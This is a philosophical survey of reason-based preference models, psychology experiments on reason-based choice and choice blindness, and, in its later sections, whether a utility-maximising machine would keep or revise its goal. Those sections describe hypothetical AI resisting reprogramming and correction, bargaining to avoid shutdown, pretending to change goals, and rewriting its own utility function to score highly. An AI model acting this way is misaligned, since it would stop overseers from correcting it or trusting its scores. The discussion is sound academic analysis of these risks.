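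The axioms rule out some changes in her preferences. When only the price matters to her, she prefers Plan 3 to Plan 4. If she also begins to care about access for everyone, she must still prefer Plan 3, since neither plan provides it.

In this example, we could give A a weight of 2 and C a weight of 1, and add up the weights for each plan. The model doesn't require weights to add up like this. For instance, chilli might count in favour of a curry and against a custard. We can say that a reason counts for or against something regardless of what other reasons are present, but only when weights are additive.

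Dietrich and List extend the model to gambles by assigning a number to each combination of reasons. The utility of an alternative is the number for the motivating reasons that are true of it. Let the numbers be 3 for both reasons, 2 for A alone, 1 for C alone and 0 for neither. Suppose a bill in parliament has a 50% chance of bringing in Plan 1 and otherwise leaves her with Plan 4. When both reasons motivate her, the bill has an expected utility of 1.5 and Plan 3 has a utility of 1, so she prefers the bill. When only the price motivates her, the bill's expected utility falls to 0.5 and Plan 3's utility is still 1, so she prefers Plan 3. Standard decision theory is the special case in which M never changes and includes enough reasons to distinguish the alternatives.

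### Three cars and a hidden circle

All the rankings in the model are transitive, but the weighing relation behind them may not be. Dietrich and List show this with a market that sells only three cars:

- a Hummer, which is fast and big (F and B);
- a Beetle, which is fast and environmentally friendly (F and E);
- a Hybrid, which is big and environmentally friendly (B and E).

A buyer might have these rankings:

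| What motivates her | Ranking |
|---|---|
| F, B and E | Hummer ~ Beetle ~ Hybrid |
| F and B | Hummer > Beetle > Hybrid |
| B and E | Hybrid > Hummer > Beetle |
| F and E | Beetle > Hybrid > Hummer |
| F only | Hummer ~ Beetle > Hybrid |
| B only | Hummer ~ Hybrid > Beetle |
| E only | Beetle ~ Hybrid > Hummer |
| None | Hummer ~ Beetle ~ Hybrid |

No ranking in the table is circular, and together the rankings satisfy both axioms. When speed and size motivate her, only F is true of the Beetle and only B is true of the Hybrid. She prefers the Beetle, so {F} > {B}. When size and the environment motivate her, she prefers the Hummer to the Beetle, so {B} > {E}. When speed and the environment motivate her, she prefers the Hybrid to the Hummer, so {E} > {F}. Her weighing relation is therefore circular.

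The circle doesn't appear in any single ranking because none requires her to compare all three reasons individually. When all three motivate her, each car has two of the features. If the market also sold a Ferrari that was only fast, an old van that was only big and a small Prius that was only environmentally friendly, she would have to rank speed, size and the environment in one transitive order.

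Dietrich and List generalise this into a condition they call weak independence. For every combination of reasons that could be true together, there must be an alternative of which exactly those reasons are true. They prove (Theorem 2) that, under this condition, the two axioms guarantee a complete and transitive weighing relation.

Even without the extra cars, the buyer may make circular choices. Suppose that when she compares two cars, only the features that distinguish them motivate her. The Beetle and the Hybrid are both environmentally friendly, so she thinks about speed and size and takes the Beetle. Between the Hybrid and the Hummer, which are both big, she takes the Hybrid. Between the Hummer and the Beetle, which are both fast, she takes the Hummer. She could therefore be drawn into the same kind of trades that the dean made with the academic.

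The model explains her choices without attributing a circular ranking to her at any moment, but this doesn't make them reasonable. If all three features motivated her at once, she would be indifferent between the cars and would have no reason to pay for any of the swaps.

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) extends the framework to another kind of context-dependence, in which motivating reasons can concern an option's relation to the context as well as its own features. The polite guest could then be avoiding "the largest slice on the plate", whatever its size.

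### A deeper preference or a response to reasons

A consistency theorist can accept all this and say that the weighing relation is the real preference. In the model, the health-care voter always puts {A} above {C}. On this view, her rankings of the plans follow from this fixed preference and how she sees the plans at the time.

Dietrich and List themselves describe this interpretation, in which a person has stable preferences among options *as she perceives them*, and different contexts change her perception. Someone who sees no difference between a caffè latte and a flat white is indifferent between them, but when she notices the difference, she may favour one because of a preference she already had. They think psychologists may have to decide whether this is a better description than one in which fundamental preferences change.

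They find it less plausible that new information explains every such change. A man fighting an addiction to alcohol may stay out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he will want to drink the wine, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything about it. People can also switch back and forth between two preferences, whereas information that rules out a possibility normally rules it out for good.

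If the weighing relation is the voter's real preference, a consistency theorist can criticise her when she supports Plan 3 with only the price in mind. By her own standard, everyone's access matters more, and she is overlooking it. This criticism comes close to the procedural view, because it compares her present choice with the one she would make if she attended to everything she cares about. It wouldn't apply if everyone's access could never motivate her, or if she gave it no weight.

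If the reasons theorist replaces motivating reasons with normative ones, the same mathematics gives the ranking a person *ought* to have, given the reasons that really count and the right way to weigh them. Dietrich and List use the example of a policy maker who supports invading an oil-producing country because he is thinking only about cheap oil. This explains his preference without justifying it. He might also consider the war but give it too little weight, and so still support the invasion. Or he might form an acceptable preference for the wrong reasons, and later defend it with good reasons that never motivated him.

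These distinctions are useful, but Dietrich and List say that the mathematics doesn't determine which reasons are normative or how to weigh them. The model can represent the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays as easily as it can represent anyone else. We only have to include pain on other days among the reasons that motivate him and leave out pain on future Tuesdays. To conclude that he is irrational, we have to add that Tuesday's pain is a reason he ought to respond to, which is what the two sides disagree about.

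The model gives the reasons view a clearer account of deliberation. Dietrich and List mention a businessman who survives a plane crash and then prefers a life of charity to one of making money. He surely knew before the crash that other people needed help, though he may also have learned something from it. They consider several explanations of how a known fact comes to motivate someone. She might form a concept she lacked, come to understand vividly what something such as war involves, or start paying attention to the fact. The third explanation leaves the most room for reasoning about ends, since she can ask which facts are good reasons and then decide to attend to those.

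The model could also help two people who disagree about the health plans. If one has considered only her own costs, the other can argue that everyone's access matters too. If they both consider costs and access but weigh them differently, their disagreement is harder to resolve. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change how people weigh reasons.

### Choosing one parent and rejecting the other

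Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, review experiments in which looking for reasons seems to make people's choices less consistent. This is surprising if deliberation is how people find out what there is reason to prefer, because looking for reasons should then improve their preferences. Shafir and his colleagues count anything that affects a decision as a reason, whether or not the person can state it, so their subject is motivating reasons.

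In one experiment, 170 people imagined serving on the jury in a custody case. Half said which parent they would award custody to, and the other half said which parent they would deny custody.

| | Award | Deny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A: average income, health and working hours; reasonable rapport with the child; relatively stable social life | 36% | 45% | 81% |
| Parent B: a higher income than average; a very close bond with the child; a very busy social life; frequent work trips; minor health problems | 64% | 55% | 119% |

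Awarding custody to one parent means denying it to the other, so the percentage of people who award custody to a parent and the percentage who deny it to that parent should add up to about 100%. But most people who were asked which parent should get custody chose Parent B, and so did most people who were asked which parent should be denied it. Shafir and colleagues explain that people look for strengths when they choose and weaknesses when they reject, and that Parent B has more of both. In terms of Dietrich and List's model, the wording of the question changes which reasons motivate people.

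In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight problems from the original research with 1,026 people online. Two problems, both about lotteries, showed effects similar to the original ones, two showed opposite effects, and four showed no effect. Parent B's total was now 101.8%. The researchers found more support for Douglas Wedell's rival explanation, that people feel a greater need to justify choosing than rejecting, and so give more weight to every difference when they choose. On this account, an option with striking features does better under "choose" if it is the more attractive one overall, and worse if it isn't.

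Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the old descriptions no longer meant the same thing. People now rated average working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child, which had once seemed neutral, as quite positive. Shafir and Cheek wrote new descriptions of the parents to restore the original balance. Among 552 people, 71% of those asked to award custody chose the new Parent B, and 57% of those asked to deny custody chose the same parent, for a total of 128%. A second version, with 564 people, gave a total of 119%.

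In *On the process and value of direct close replications*, Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025) defended repeating the original materials and stood by their count of two successes in eight. Both sides may be right about their own experiments. Shafir and Cheek registered their new tests in advance, so the effect is probably real for parents described in that way. But if researchers have to balance the descriptions so carefully to produce the effect, we can't learn much from it about how often people make inconsistent choices outside the laboratory.

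### Waiting for a reason to decide

Shafir and colleagues also describe experiments in which a second good option made people less willing to take either. When a shop had a popular Sony CD player on sale for one day at $99, 66% of students said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. When a better Aiwa player was also on sale, for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% chose to wait. But when the second player was an inferior Aiwa at $105, 73% chose the Sony, because the clearly worse alternative gave students an extra reason to buy it.

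Someone who prefers the Sony to waiting should still prefer it when another player is available. People might wait because a second good player suggests that there are more bargains to find, but this can't explain a similar experiment with real prizes. Students who had earned $1.50 could exchange it for a metal pen, and 75% did. When they could have either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, only 47% gave up the money.

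In another study, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told they had passed, 54% would buy it, as would 57% of those told they had failed. Of those who wouldn't know the result until after the offer had expired, only 32% would buy it, while 61% would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir suggest that students who know the result have a clear reason to go, to reward or console themselves, while those who don't know it lack a clear reason, even though they would have one whether they had passed or failed.

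Many of these students seem to be paying for information that won't affect their choice, which conflicts with Savage's sure-thing principle. When another group considered both cases, two-thirds made the same choice whether they had passed or failed. So a wish to go only after passing, or only after failing, probably doesn't explain why so many paid to know the result.

Tversky and Shafir found the same pattern with a gamble that offered an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Among 98 students who imagined having already played once, 69% said they would play again if they had won and 59% if they had lost, but only 36% if they didn't yet know the result. According to FORRT's replication page on *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, a 2021 study by Ziano and colleagues reproduced the holiday result but not the gambling one.

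Sometimes people seem to reject a good option because they can't defend choosing it. When a cake mix brand offered to sell its buyers a collector's plate, which most people didn't want and nobody had to buy, the share choosing that brand fell from 31% to 14%. Kivetz (1999), in *Advances in Research on Mental Accounting and Reason-Based Choice*, describes people in such cases as choosing reasons rather than options, and says that this can make their preferences intransitive.

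A reasons theorist doesn't have to defend any of these people. If frequent travel makes Parent B less suitable, it does so by the same amount whether the jurors are awarding custody or denying it, so some of them must have given it the wrong weight. The experiments are a problem for the more optimistic claim that people who look for reasons will usually find the right ones and weigh them properly. Shafir and colleagues report that an obviously worse option has more influence when people expect to justify their decisions. They also cite work suggesting that analysing one's reasons can lead to a worse choice.

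If a juror gave conflicting answers to the two questions, we would know that she had misjudged something but not what, as with the academic's circular preferences. Shafir and colleagues observe that people generally follow the axioms when they can see that the axioms apply, though many people who reconsidered the Allais gambles did not. The researchers conclude that the axioms work as arguments in people's deliberations, not as laws that govern their choices. If so, the wish to be consistent can itself motivate a preference.

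### Reasons for a face they didn't choose

Psychologists have also found that people will explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, in 3 of the 15 trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People failed to notice 87% of the switches at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment ended.

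Most of them then explained why they had preferred the face they were holding. Some mentioned features that only this face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. Others mentioned features of the face they had really chosen, although it was no longer in front of them. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers who compared the language of these explanations with that of genuine ones found no significant differences. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out that people noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it.

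Researchers call this effect "choice blindness". Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, say that it has appeared in many kinds of choice, and that right after the switch people even come to like the substituted option more. The effect also extends beyond judgments of attractiveness. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, experimenters moved three of each person's questionnaire answers by an average of more than half the length of the scale. People corrected 61% of the changes and accepted the other 39%.

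Later experiments suggest that people don't lose track of their preferences as completely as the first one implied. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how sympathetic they found 20 faces, and then changed three of each person's ratings by three points. People missed about 41% of the changes. But when they were told that some ratings were false and tried to recall their own, they gave the false rating in only 3% of trials. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports pupil and behavioural evidence that people may detect a switch without saying so.

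These results make it harder to test Dietrich and List's model by asking people what motivates them, since a sincere answer may be wrong. They also weaken an argument for the reasons view. Bradley describes deliberation as an attempt to work out which options are desirable, and this seems right partly because deliberating feels that way. But the people in Johansson's experiment presumably also felt that they were reporting how they had made up their minds.

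But someone who is wrong about why she chose a face can still be right about what is attractive in the one she is holding. If both women are attractive, a person who praises the second woman's smile may be responding to a good reason for preferring her. The case is also a problem for the consistency theorist, who wants to take the person's preference as given, because the person chose one face and a minute later sincerely defended the other.

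## A machine with a fixed utility function: whether it has reason to change its goal

People who defend choosing a face they turned down a minute earlier may have no settled preference that a theorist can take as given. A machine could have one, because its designers can write down its utility function. The standard example is a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips. Suppose its owners offer to reprogram it to maximise staples instead. It predicts that if it refuses, it will make 1,000 paperclips, and if it accepts, it will finish the 10 paperclips already on the bench and then make 1,000 staples.

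| | Paperclips | Staples | Utility by its present goal | Utility by the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Switch to staples | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The machine has to decide before anyone reprograms it, so it uses its current function, which counts only paperclips. Keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and switching to staples is worth 10, so it refuses to switch. A staple-maximiser would have accepted, but the machine isn't one yet. To reach this decision, the machine only has to recognise that a staple-maximiser would make very few paperclips. It doesn't need to dislike change or care about its own character.

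Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a human version of the argument. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he opposes murder and would expect to commit murders after taking it.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and expects it in agents with almost any final goal, meaning a goal they pursue for its own sake. Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008. Goals that only serve other goals change with circumstances. The paperclip machine will stop making its own wire as soon as it can buy wire more cheaply, just as the walker leaves her umbrella at home when the forecast improves.

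### What consistency leaves out

Having consistent preferences at any one time isn't enough to explain why the machine refuses to change its goal. A machine could maximise paperclips on Mondays and staples on Tuesdays and still satisfy every axiom on both days, like the man who doesn't care about pain on a future Tuesday until that Tuesday arrives.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what else the argument needs. In one of their models, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. Write u₁ for its function on the first day, u₂ for its function on the second, and so on. If we ignore the discount that the model applies to later days, the agent could add up the value of a future in two ways:

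- by its present goal: u₁(day 1) + u₁(day 2) + u₁(day 3) + …
- by whatever goal it has each day: u₁(day 1) + u₂(day 2) + u₃(day 3) + …

Suppose the paperclip machine would finish the 10 paperclips on the first day and make staples after that. By the first sum, switching is worth 10 and keeping the goal is worth 1,000, as before. By the second, switching is worth 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the machine should switch. It could score even higher by the second sum if it adopted a function that gives everything the highest possible score.

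Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that sends its moves as text and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. If the agent values its future by whatever utility function it will have then, this command is better than any chess move.

Either kind of machine can rank gambles by the expected value of its sum, so both can satisfy all the axioms. To predict that a machine will keep its goal, we have to assume that it uses the first sum.

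We also have to assume that the machine foresees how changing its goal would change its later choices. If it expected to go on choosing by its present goal whatever it did to itself, it would predict 1,000 paperclips even after switching to staples, and might accept the switch for a small reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that has this foresight and uses its current utility function will not change itself in ways that matter to its behaviour, though it may still rewrite its code to run faster. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed only that at least one of the agent's best policies leaves its goal unchanged.

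The goal must also concern the future. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible with its next action. Two actions would each produce 10, but one would also change its goal to making cakes. The machine has no reason to avoid that action. This example comes from an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which questions whether rationality requires anyone to keep a goal.

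### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent can meet this standard and still abandon its goal. The agent takes the means to its goal while it has the goal, and once it has dropped the goal, it can't be failing to take the means to an end it no longer has.

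One of the paper's critics gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all day, doesn't press it, and leaves the wall half-finished. On Southan and colleagues' view, she has done nothing instrumentally irrational on either day. The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and knew she had to press the button to get one.

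Philosophers often hold that a person can satisfy the requirement to take the means to her ends by giving up the end, which gives Southan's side some support. Talia, who doesn't bother to keep a running total of her blades of grass, could satisfy it equally well by keeping one or by giving up the count. If she may give up a pointless end, it is hard to see why instrumental rationality alone should forbid a machine to give up its goal of making paperclips.

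But besides intending to make paperclips, the machine has a utility function that ranks whole futures, including those in which it changes its goal. The future in which it switches to staples contains 990 fewer paperclips than the one in which it keeps its goal, so choosing to switch would go against its own ranking. The critics are therefore right about this machine. Southan and colleagues are right that we can't assume every intelligent agent is like it, since an agent could intend to bring something about without ranking all possible futures by that intention.

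In the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one commenter accepts much of this but still expects people to build machines that protect their goals. He argues that humans are roughly like this and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that aren't. This prediction is about engineering and doesn't follow from the definition of rationality.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks which choices decision theory favours when an agent's basic desires are chosen at random. He finds a bias towards choices that preserve those desires. This gives Bostrom some support, though a bias allows exceptions.

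### When changing a goal pays

The owners in the first example offered the machine nothing for switching. If they had offered 991 extra paperclips, it would have accepted, because switching would then have been worth 1,001.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe a more realistic bargain. A paperclip machine has become about as intelligent as its programmers, who fear it will one day turn them into paperclips. They want to keep it running but need reassurance. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was no longer at risk of being switched off. It could pretend to change its goal, but they would probably find out. So it actually changes its utility function, giving equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

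Suppose the programmers will switch the machine off after it makes 10 paperclips unless it changes its goal, and it expects to make 400 with the new goal. By its original utility function, changing is worth 400 and refusing is worth 10. It changes its goal because that option scores higher by its original function, which is also why the first machine kept its goal.

Miller and colleagues argue that a machine can gain more by changing its utility function than by just behaving as if it had, because other agents may respond to the function itself. They imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will shoot you unless your utility function changes. Changing only your behaviour won't satisfy him. So the machine gains from changing its function only if it cares how others treat it and they can see, at least partly, what the function is. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases from their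 proof by assuming that what the agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself.

Miller and colleagues give several other examples:

- Two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent has done the same, in which case both get nothing.
- An agent that expects blackmail can make itself hate giving in, so that nobody has a reason to threaten it.
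- A paperclip machine that expects to meet enemies can make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies will then make green paperclips to hurt it, which is just what its original goal required.

The machine in these examples is like Odysseus tied to the mast, except that it gives up some of its aims and can't be sure what its new ones will lead it to do. Odysseus kept his aims and lost only the power to act on a temptation.

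Another of their stories shows how badly this can end. A paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine form an alliance, and each adopts a function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 200 paperclips and 200 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 1,000 thumbtacks. By the shared function,

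U(war) = ½ × 200 + ½ × 200 = 200

U(giving in) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1,000 = 500.

So they give in, and the machine's utility function, which once favored paperclips, now counts against them. The machine made both changes voluntarily, and each was the best choice by the function it had at the time. By its original function, giving in is worth 0 and war is worth 200.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the machine could have protected itself by adding a rule to its new utility function forbidding any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But its allies would trust it less if they thought it could easily abandon its new goal for the old one, so protecting paperclips more firmly would leave it with less to offer in a bargain.

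Bostrom lists further exceptions. A machine might have the final goal of becoming compassionate, or it might delete a part of its utility function that takes up memory and will almost certainly never matter. People sometimes change their goals knowingly too. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

Each of these machines changes its goal because the change serves a goal it already had, not because it has discovered that paperclips aren't worth wanting. Defenders of the reasons view think a rational agent could also give up its final goal because it recognises that the goal isn't worth pursuing.

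### Intelligence without good ends

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" seems to rule out relying on a machine to change its goal when it has reason to. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", so a machine could be far cleverer than any human and aim only to count the grains of sand on an island.

This resembles Hume's view that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. Bostrom's claim, however, is about intelligence rather than rationality. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He takes no position on whether Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays is irrational. The man may fail to respond to some objective reason and still be excellent at planning his week,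 and Bostrom's definition requires only that kind of skill.

A defender of the reasons view can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and say that the paperclip machine is both highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense and deeply irrational. The thesis is about which agents are possible, while the two views disagree about which of those agents to call rational.

Bostrom also denies that his thesis depends on Hume's theory of motivation, on which beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Even if beliefs about what is good could motivate an agent by themselves, a strong enough standing desire for paperclips might outweigh them. A very intelligent machine might also never form such beliefs, or might have nothing that works like a human belief or desire.

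Arbital argues that silly goals need not make an agent less capable. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would do scientific research, build factories, and keep ourselves fed. If we could work this out for the money, a machine could presumably do the same calculations with paperclips as its final goal.

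The argument is persuasive about planning, but it assumes that an agent's final goal plays no part in how it becomes intelligent. People who made paperclips for the aliens would have learned to reason as children, while they cared about many other things. The comparison therefore shows that a mind like ours could pursue paperclips very well, but not that a mind could become that capable if it had never cared about anything else.

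Miller and colleagues think the thesis is also too strong if it means that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. Among powerful rivals, a more intelligent machine will see more advantages in changing its goal, so its goal will depend partly on its intelligence. But they accept the weaker claim that for almost any combination of goal and intelligence, there is some environment in which an agent could have both. They add that their argument gives no reason to think advanced AI is less dangerous.

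### Seeing reasons and being moved by them

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that defenders of the thesis underestimate what intelligence includes. As Dung summarises their view in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, human beings can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a "superintelligence", which is supposed to surpass us in every kind of thinking, should be able to ask this too. It should then realise that making only paperclips isn't worthwhile. Müller and Cannon allow that the thesis may be true of intelligence in a narrow sense, but they think it is false in the sense needed to argue that such a machine would threaten human existence.

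Dung replies that they have shown only what the machine would be *able* to do. It might be better than any philosopher at working out what it ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, without any motive to act on its conclusions. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will evaluate any change to that goal by how many paperclips would result, and that will usually be fewer than if it kept the goal.

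This reply shows that moral knowledge doesn't guarantee moral behaviour. But Dung also relies on the claim that a consideration can motivate a superintelligence only if it serves the machine's existing goals, and defenders of the reasons view deny that people are limited in this way. The businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes himself to charity doesn't seem to have calculated that charity would make him richer. If people can be moved by considerations that serve none of their existing goals, we need an argument that a machine can't be.

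Dung suggests two reasons why a machine might not revise its final goals, even though humans seem to revise theirs. The first is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But this leaves out much of what people live and sometimes die for, and hunger strikers show that people can refuse to act even on a basic drive. The second, more convincing reason is that designers may fix a machine's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, whereas human goals and reasoning develop together.

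He takes his evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high score from a "reward function". Engineers can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, even a pointless one. Game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points without playing the game as intended. If the reward function sets the goal and training supplies the skill, the goal and the skill seem to be independent.

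Dung admits that this may not hold for the wide range of skills a superintelligence would need, since perhaps not every reward function could produce them. A system's final goal is also harder to identify when engineers have trained it in other ways. People who revise their ends draw on much broader abilities than a system that has learned one game, in which it goes in circles to collect points.

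The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested, in a 2020 essay that Dung discusses, that those abilities might be connected. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to other features of the world partly by the same means. If so, a machine that became generally intelligent might usually acquire some moral sensitivity along the way, and engineers might not be able to remove it without damaging its other abilities. Railton doesn't claim that this must happen. Even if he is right about people, we would need evidence from machines to know whether they learn the same way.

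Olle Häggström, one of Miller's co-authors, has constructed a more ambitious argument from three claims in moral philosophy:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent could know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.

Together, these claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The first and third have respectable support. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards the first, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the third, called moral internalism.

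Dung thinks the argument misunderstands internalism, which is about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might write brilliantly about ethics yet feel no inclination to behave well. A strict internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but she says that when he calls killing wrong, he isn't making a sincere moral judgement, however well he can predict what others would call wrong. Dung remarks that this is not comforting, since the internalist could say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone for their atoms.

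One could similarly define "rational" so that a machine with pointless ends isn't rational, or even intelligent. Arbital replies that a definition doesn't change what the machine can do. If it can build vast structures around stars to collect their energy, it is just as powerful whatever we call it. That is a good reason for engineers not to rely on the definition, but it leaves open whether the definition is correct, since a person can be both dangerous and irrational.

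### Machines that reason about their ends

If intelligence alone won't give a machine good ends, its designers could try to make it responsive to reasons. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that designers should. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of what he calls the "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it finds efficient ways to achieve it. Russell compares the danger to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He would rather have machines that try to learn what people want.

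Wright and Sparks think he should have gone further, because people sometimes want things that aren't worth having. In their view, a machine should be able to judge which ends are good and adopt them because they are good. They say a machine that fails to do what there is good reason to do isn't really intelligent, however well it satisfies our preferences. They don't claim that machines could have the kind of moral freedom Immanuel Kant attributed to humans.

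If their proposal worked, it would help with the paperclip machine. The designers would not need to have foreseen every problem, because the machine could see that paperclips don't matter very much. But they don't say in any detail how to build such a machine. An engineer would need to train it on examples of good and bad ends, and it might learn the examples without grasping what makes the ends good. It would also sometimes refuse to do what its users wanted because it judged their ends to be bad. That is an advantage when its judgement is better than theirs, but otherwise it is what people fear about such machines.

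Grietzer (2026), in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, objects to the assumption that a rational agent needs final goals. He thinks that people act rationally by taking part in "practices" such as mathematics, friendship and art. A practice has its own standards for judging actions, and actions that meet those standards tend to make further good actions possible. He draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics of many kinds. A mathematician who proves an elegant theorem is doing mathematics well and helping herself and others to go on doing it well, which is more than producing a unit of value or finding a means to some later good.

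Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty in this way promotes it honestly. A machine that only maximised the amount of honesty in the world might lie if that would make a thousand other people more truthful, whereas one that had learned honesty as a practice would look for an honest way to persuade them.

The two machines do differ, but Grietzer's point has to be about how a machine deliberates and what it treats as a reason, not whether it has a utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that any pattern of behaviour maximises *some* function, which is the emptiness problem that arose with Maurice's holidays.

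Grietzer admits it is hard to say where a practice ends. A machine devoted to mathematics might conclude that it should take over the planet to get more computing power. He thinks a takeover would plausibly fall outside mathematics as mathematicians understand it, but calls the issue nuanced. He suggests giving the machine a second practice for handling resources and maintenance. He also considers machines that support human practices, as a good therapist supports a couple's relationship without becoming part of it. He accepts that such a machine might harm outsiders to help the people it serves.

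Bad practices can sustain themselves too. A fanatic who would sacrifice everything to keep his sect pure may promote purity by pure means, and each act of devotion may inspire more. To explain why a machine should learn mathematics or kindness rather than the fanatic's practice, Grietzer needs a standard other than whether a practice sustains itself. He argues that virtues such as kindness are especially stable under the pressures of training and social life. That would be useful to engineers if true, but a trait can be stable without being good.

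In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated 2026), Chai and Railton argue that the ability to revise final goals is a normal part of agency. Animals and people change their ends as well as their plans. An agent with built-in responses may do well in familiar situations but will adapt less well to new ones. Chai and Railton also doubt that machines that always obeyed their users would be safe, since some users are malicious. Children as young as three or four begin to resist adults' requests that seem harmful or unfair, and Chai and Railton think machines need some of the same independence. They would align machines with widely shared ethical and epistemic principles, such as those against coercion and deception, and they compare this training to an upbringing.

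Other designs keep machines closer to human control. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) recommends machines that are unsure what people want and can leave some options unranked.

### The risk of revising badly

Chai and Railton acknowledge that their proposal to give machines more freedom to choose their ends could turn out badly. Evolution gave human beings a tendency to cooperate, and a child's upbringing builds on it. Machines start without that tendency, although they learn from text that people wrote.

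They hope that machines will nevertheless have their own reasons to accept moral rules. An agent with almost any goal needs some security and resources, and it benefits if others don't cheat or dominate it. A machine that took control of everything would threaten other machines as much as it would threaten us. This is an old argument for a social contract, and it may work among agents of roughly equal power. But it gives each machine only an instrumental reason to cooperate. Miller and colleagues observe that a machine far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need to worry about how others treat it. Bostrom warns that a machine that behaves well for instrumental reasons may stop as soon as its circumstances change.

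A machine that can revise its goals also needs a way to decide which revisions to accept. If it judges them by its present goal, it will usually reject them, as the paperclip machine did. If it judges them by the goal it would have afterwards, it may choose whichever goal is easiest to satisfy, like the chess player that awards itself full marks. Miller and colleagues would say that a machine that tampers with its own score never had the goal we thought it had, and was only trying to raise the score. That may be the right diagnosis, but it doesn't solve the problem for people who wanted the machine to play chess.

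The reasons view offers a third standard, that the machine should accept a new goal if there is better reason to pursue it. But the machine has to apply this standard with the judgement it already has. For example, if its training has taught it to overvalue order, it may examine its goals carefully, conclude that they leave people too free, and replace them with worse ones. People make this kind of mistake too, but usually slowly and among others who can argue with them or stop them.

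Fixing the goal avoids this danger, but it also preserves any mistake the designers made. The paperclip machine would resist correction by its owners for the same reason that it refused to maximise staples. If they discovered that they should have asked for only 100 paperclips, it would calculate that accepting the correction would mean 900 fewer paperclips, so it would prefer to keep its current goal.

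## An assistant that serves a miser: modelling people as fixed utility functions

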